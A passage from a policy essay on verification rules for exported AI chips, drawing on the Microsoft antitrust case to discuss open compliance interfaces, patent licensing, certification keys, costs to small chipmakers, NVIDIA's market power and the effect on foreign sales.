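The case is therefore evidence that a closed interface can help a dominant firm, but it is weaker evidence that opening the interface later will restore competition. By 2004, many technicians had trained on Windows servers, which encouraged more offices to buy them. AI chips are at an earlier stage, because no government has yet required a particular compliance interface. Publishing an interface before companies build their data centres around it should be easier than opening a private one afterwards.

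### A rule that any chip maker could meet

To keep the market open, a rule should specify a function and a test rather than a product. For example, it could require a chip to sign a random number with a registered key and return the signature within a set time. Any maker could design a circuit to do that. The US export formula already works this way, since officials can calculate TPP as easily for an AMD or Huawei chip as for an NVIDIA chip. If a rule required "Fleet Intelligence or an equivalent", someone would have to decide what counted as equivalent, and NVIDIA would know the most about how to judge that.

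The test also has to be precise. In March 2007 Microsoft asked the Commission exactly what it should charge, and the Commission replied that setting the price was not its job. That reply was legally understandable, but a "reasonable" price gave neither side a number to check. If a chip rule required "reasonable accuracy" from an operation counter, companies could argue for years about whether a 5% error was acceptable.

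Barrett's reviews showed that a maker's word is weak evidence that its specification is complete. A better test is whether engineers with no connection to the maker can build a working product from the document alone. The IETF, which publishes many internet standards, requires at least two independent, compatible implementations before it gives a specification its highest status. A chip regulator could wait to adopt a specification until two unrelated makers had passed the tests using only the published text. This would take longer than adopting NVIDIA's system as it stands, but it would expose missing details while they were still easy to fix.

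Competitors also need prompt access to later changes in an interface. The Commission required Microsoft to disclose new protocols as soon as it had a working and reasonably stable version. Otherwise, Microsoft's own servers would always have had a head start. If NVIDIA proposed a new attestation format, the regulator should publish it to every maker at the same time and keep accepting the old format until the other makers supported the new one.

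### Patents and licence fees

A published specification is of little use to a company that cannot afford the patents on it. Standards bodies generally ask patent holders to license on reasonable terms, though not necessarily for free. But a patent becomes far more valuable once a law requires everyone to use it. Microsoft could not charge for its "strategic value", and patent holders likewise should not be able to charge for value that a compute law creates.

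The form of the fee also matters. A royalty of 0.4% on a $30,000 chip would be $120, which the maker would probably pass on to customers. Gore and van Rooijen explain that, in economic theory, a fixed fee is not passed on in this way, though a large one could keep out a small company. The €10,000 fee for Microsoft's documents was low enough to avoid both problems. Percentage royalties also work badly for free software, because its developers have no sales revenue and do not know how many copies people make. That would matter for verification programs that regulators want anyone to be able to run and inspect.

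A simple solution is to make royalty-free licensing a condition of helping to write the standard. Caliptra's licence already includes rights to its contributors' patents. But the licence cannot bind outsiders, so a company that stayed out of the project could still claim that the standard used its invention. The regulator should therefore ask for patent claims before adopting a specification, while it can still change the design to avoid them.

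### Tests, certifiers and keys

Samba's experience also supports giving every maker access to the tests. Its developers received Microsoft's documents in late 2007 but did not release a compatible version of Active Directory until December 2012. They credited both the documents and compatibility testing by Microsoft's engineers. The five-year delay suggests that documents and testing work better together, though it does not prove that the documents were inadequate, since Samba was a free-software project with limited staff.

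Publishing the tests makes cheating easier, as Volkswagen showed when it cheated on a predictable laboratory test. A regulator could publish the test software and scoring rules but choose the inputs at random on the day of the test. Makers would then know what their chips had to do but could not store the answers in advance.

Several bodies should be able to certify the results, and none of them should compete with the companies they judge. NVIDIA would have a conflict of interest if it certified AMD's chips. A single independent laboratory would avoid that conflict but could charge high prices or become a bottleneck. With several laboratories, chipmakers may choose the most lenient. The regulator could reduce this risk by assigning laboratories at random and having a second one repeat some tests.

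Controlling the keys gives a company more power than controlling certification. If AMD's chips could prove compliance only through certificates that NVIDIA issued, NVIDIA could make every AMD chip in a country non-compliant overnight by revoking those certificates. The Microsoft case is only a partial parallel. Microsoft could disrupt a rival's product by changing its own protocols but could not declare the product illegal, so control over keys calls for a stronger safeguard.

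Each maker could keep its own root key, as NVIDIA does now, while the regulator published a list of the roots it accepted. Web browsers use a similar system to recognise certificates from many issuers. Makers would report stolen keys, but only the regulator could remove a competitor's root from the list, and it would hear that company's side first unless the danger was immediate. This would stop a rival from abusing the power to remove roots, though the government would still hold that power.

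Finally, reviewers must not carry secrets from one client to another. The Commission asked Sun, IBM, Oracle and other competitors for their opinions of Microsoft's documents. This was sensible for an interface specification, which those companies were going to use anyway, but showing a chip's RTL to competitors would give away the design that the review is supposed to protect. Few outside engineers can review an advanced AI chip, so the same laboratory may examine NVIDIA's design in March and AMD's in June. It should use separate teams and computers, and bar reviewers from joining a client's competitor for a period afterwards. Such rules are hard to enforce because engineers cannot forget what they have seen, so the best protection is to keep the confidential part of the review small.

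### What compliance costs a small maker

Even an open interface can exclude small companies if it is expensive to support. Barrett estimated that implementing Microsoft's specifications would take 300 engineers three years. At an assumed €100,000 per engineer per year, that would cost €90 million, or 9,000 times the fee for the documents. A compliance interface for AI chips should be much simpler than a complete system for managing office networks, and it needs to stay simple enough for small companies to support.

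Location checks are a more direct example. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, estimates they would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers. Each would cost about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The table compares a large and a small exporter, using invented sales figures and an assumed cost of $500,000 for one security evaluation.

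| Cost per chip | Exports 1 million chips a year | Exports 10,000 chips a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own landmark network | $2.50 to $12.50 | $250 to $1,250 |
| Share of a joint network, by number of chips | About $2.50 to $12.40 | About $2.50 to $12.40 |
| One evaluation a year | $0.50 | $50 |

A private network could add about 4% to the price of the small company's $30,000 chip. A shared network, such as the third-party service that CSET recommends, would remove almost all of that disadvantage. Using existing cloud servers might reduce the cost further, since a demonstration on H100s used Google's.

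The $500,000 evaluation fee would add less than 1% to the cost of designing a chip, which the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. Delay is a bigger barrier. Makers typically release new AI chips every one or two years, so a six-month evaluation could use up a quarter to a half of the time before the next generation appears. NVIDIA can sell its older chips while it waits, but a start-up with only one product may have nothing to sell. A regulator could reduce the delay by evaluating the compliance block before the rest of the chip is finished, and by accepting the same block in later products without a full new review.

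### If NVIDIA's attestation became the official method

NVIDIA is in a strong position to supply that method. It held more than 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI, according to estimates from 2025. AMD is its closest direct rival and has won large orders, including one from OpenAI. Intel has a very small share.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta design their own AI chips, but cloud companies have mostly offered theirs through their own services rather than selling them to other data centres. In China, NVIDIA had 54% of the market and Huawei 28%, according to one 2025 estimate. NVIDIA's share has probably fallen since, because Beijing has discouraged H20 purchases and H200 sales started slowly.

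NVIDIA also benefits from CUDA, the programming software that many AI developers use and that OECD researchers describe as essentially the industry standard. A developer who has written code for CUDA has a reason to buy NVIDIA's next chip, much as an office with Windows-trained technicians had a reason to buy another Windows server. Making NVIDIA's attestation the official method would add another reason, because a data centre that switched to AMD would need new compliance arrangements as well as new code.

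AMD would probably lose most, because it sells to the same customers. Start-ups would also suffer, since they have the least money to adapt to someone else's system. Google and Amazon could more easily build a separate method for chips that stay in their own data centres, if the government accepted it. Huawei would be largely unaffected by an American rule and might gain customers who disliked the rule.

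The government would also gain, because a method that already works on most of the world's AI chips could start sooner than one that the industry still had to agree on. It could reasonably accept NVIDIA's reports for a fixed period, say two years, provided that NVIDIA licensed the format for free and the regulator ran the list of accepted keys. Much of the work is already done, because the messages follow public standards. Without a firm end date, though, the temporary method could become permanent as data centres built their procedures around it.

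Competition authorities might step in later, but they are slow. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had broken antitrust law in connection with its purchase of the network equipment maker Mellanox, completed in 2020. Such a case can punish past conduct, but, as the Microsoft case showed, it may not bring back competitors who have already lost their customers.

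### Lost sales and added sales

Chip companies' main commercial objection is that mandatory checks will drive foreign buyers to rivals. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups told Congress that the tracking requirements were "burdensome" and could cost too much without achieving their goals. According to Transformer, NVIDIA fears that foreign customers will lose trust in its products, and critics of the Chip Security Act warn that buyers may turn to Huawei.

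The best evidence that buyers would refuse a chip because of location checks is China's reaction to the H20, although Beijing also wanted to help its own chip makers and might have discouraged purchases anyway. The industry has published little to show how many buyers elsewhere would do the same.

Those buyers also have few alternatives now. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that the company's technology went into 99% of the world's AI accelerators, and US rules bar Huawei from using TSMC's factories. Transformer described Chinese chips in 2025 as far behind American ones in quality and scale. A cloud company in Malaysia might dislike being tracked but still buy from NVIDIA. The objection will become stronger if Huawei can make enough competitive chips to export, so the effect on sales could be small in 2027 and large in 2032.

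Supporters of verification reply that it could allow sales that governments would otherwise refuse. An official who might reject an order from Malaysia because the chips could be moved elsewhere might approve it if their location could be checked every day. The January 2026 policy on the H200 partly supports this argument, because it opened the way to sales in China on condition of laboratory tests and checks on buyers. But the White House also wanted American chip makers to keep their market share, and the policy brought in tariff revenue, so the tests may have made the sales easier to defend without being the reason for them.

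The balance depends on how many sales are at stake on each side. Let S be the number of chips a company already sells abroad, R the number it could sell if governments did not refuse, and u the share of those refused sales that verification would allow. If verification drives away a share f of existing sales, the company gains overall only if

uR > fS.

Suppose a company sells one million chips abroad each year and governments block orders for another 100,000. If verification led governments to allow half of the blocked orders, the company would gain 50,000 sales, but losing 5% of its existing sales would cancel that gain. Verification is a much better prospect for the company where governments block most orders, as the United States has done for advanced chips bound for China, provided the buyer accepts the checks.

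Neither side has published reliable values for f or u. NVIDIA's new requirement for foreign neoclouds offers a chance to estimate f. If those companies order fewer NVIDIA chips while their AMD orders hold steady, the industry will have better evidence. The Commerce Department could estimate u by recording how often a buyer's agreement to location checks turns a likely refusal into an approval.
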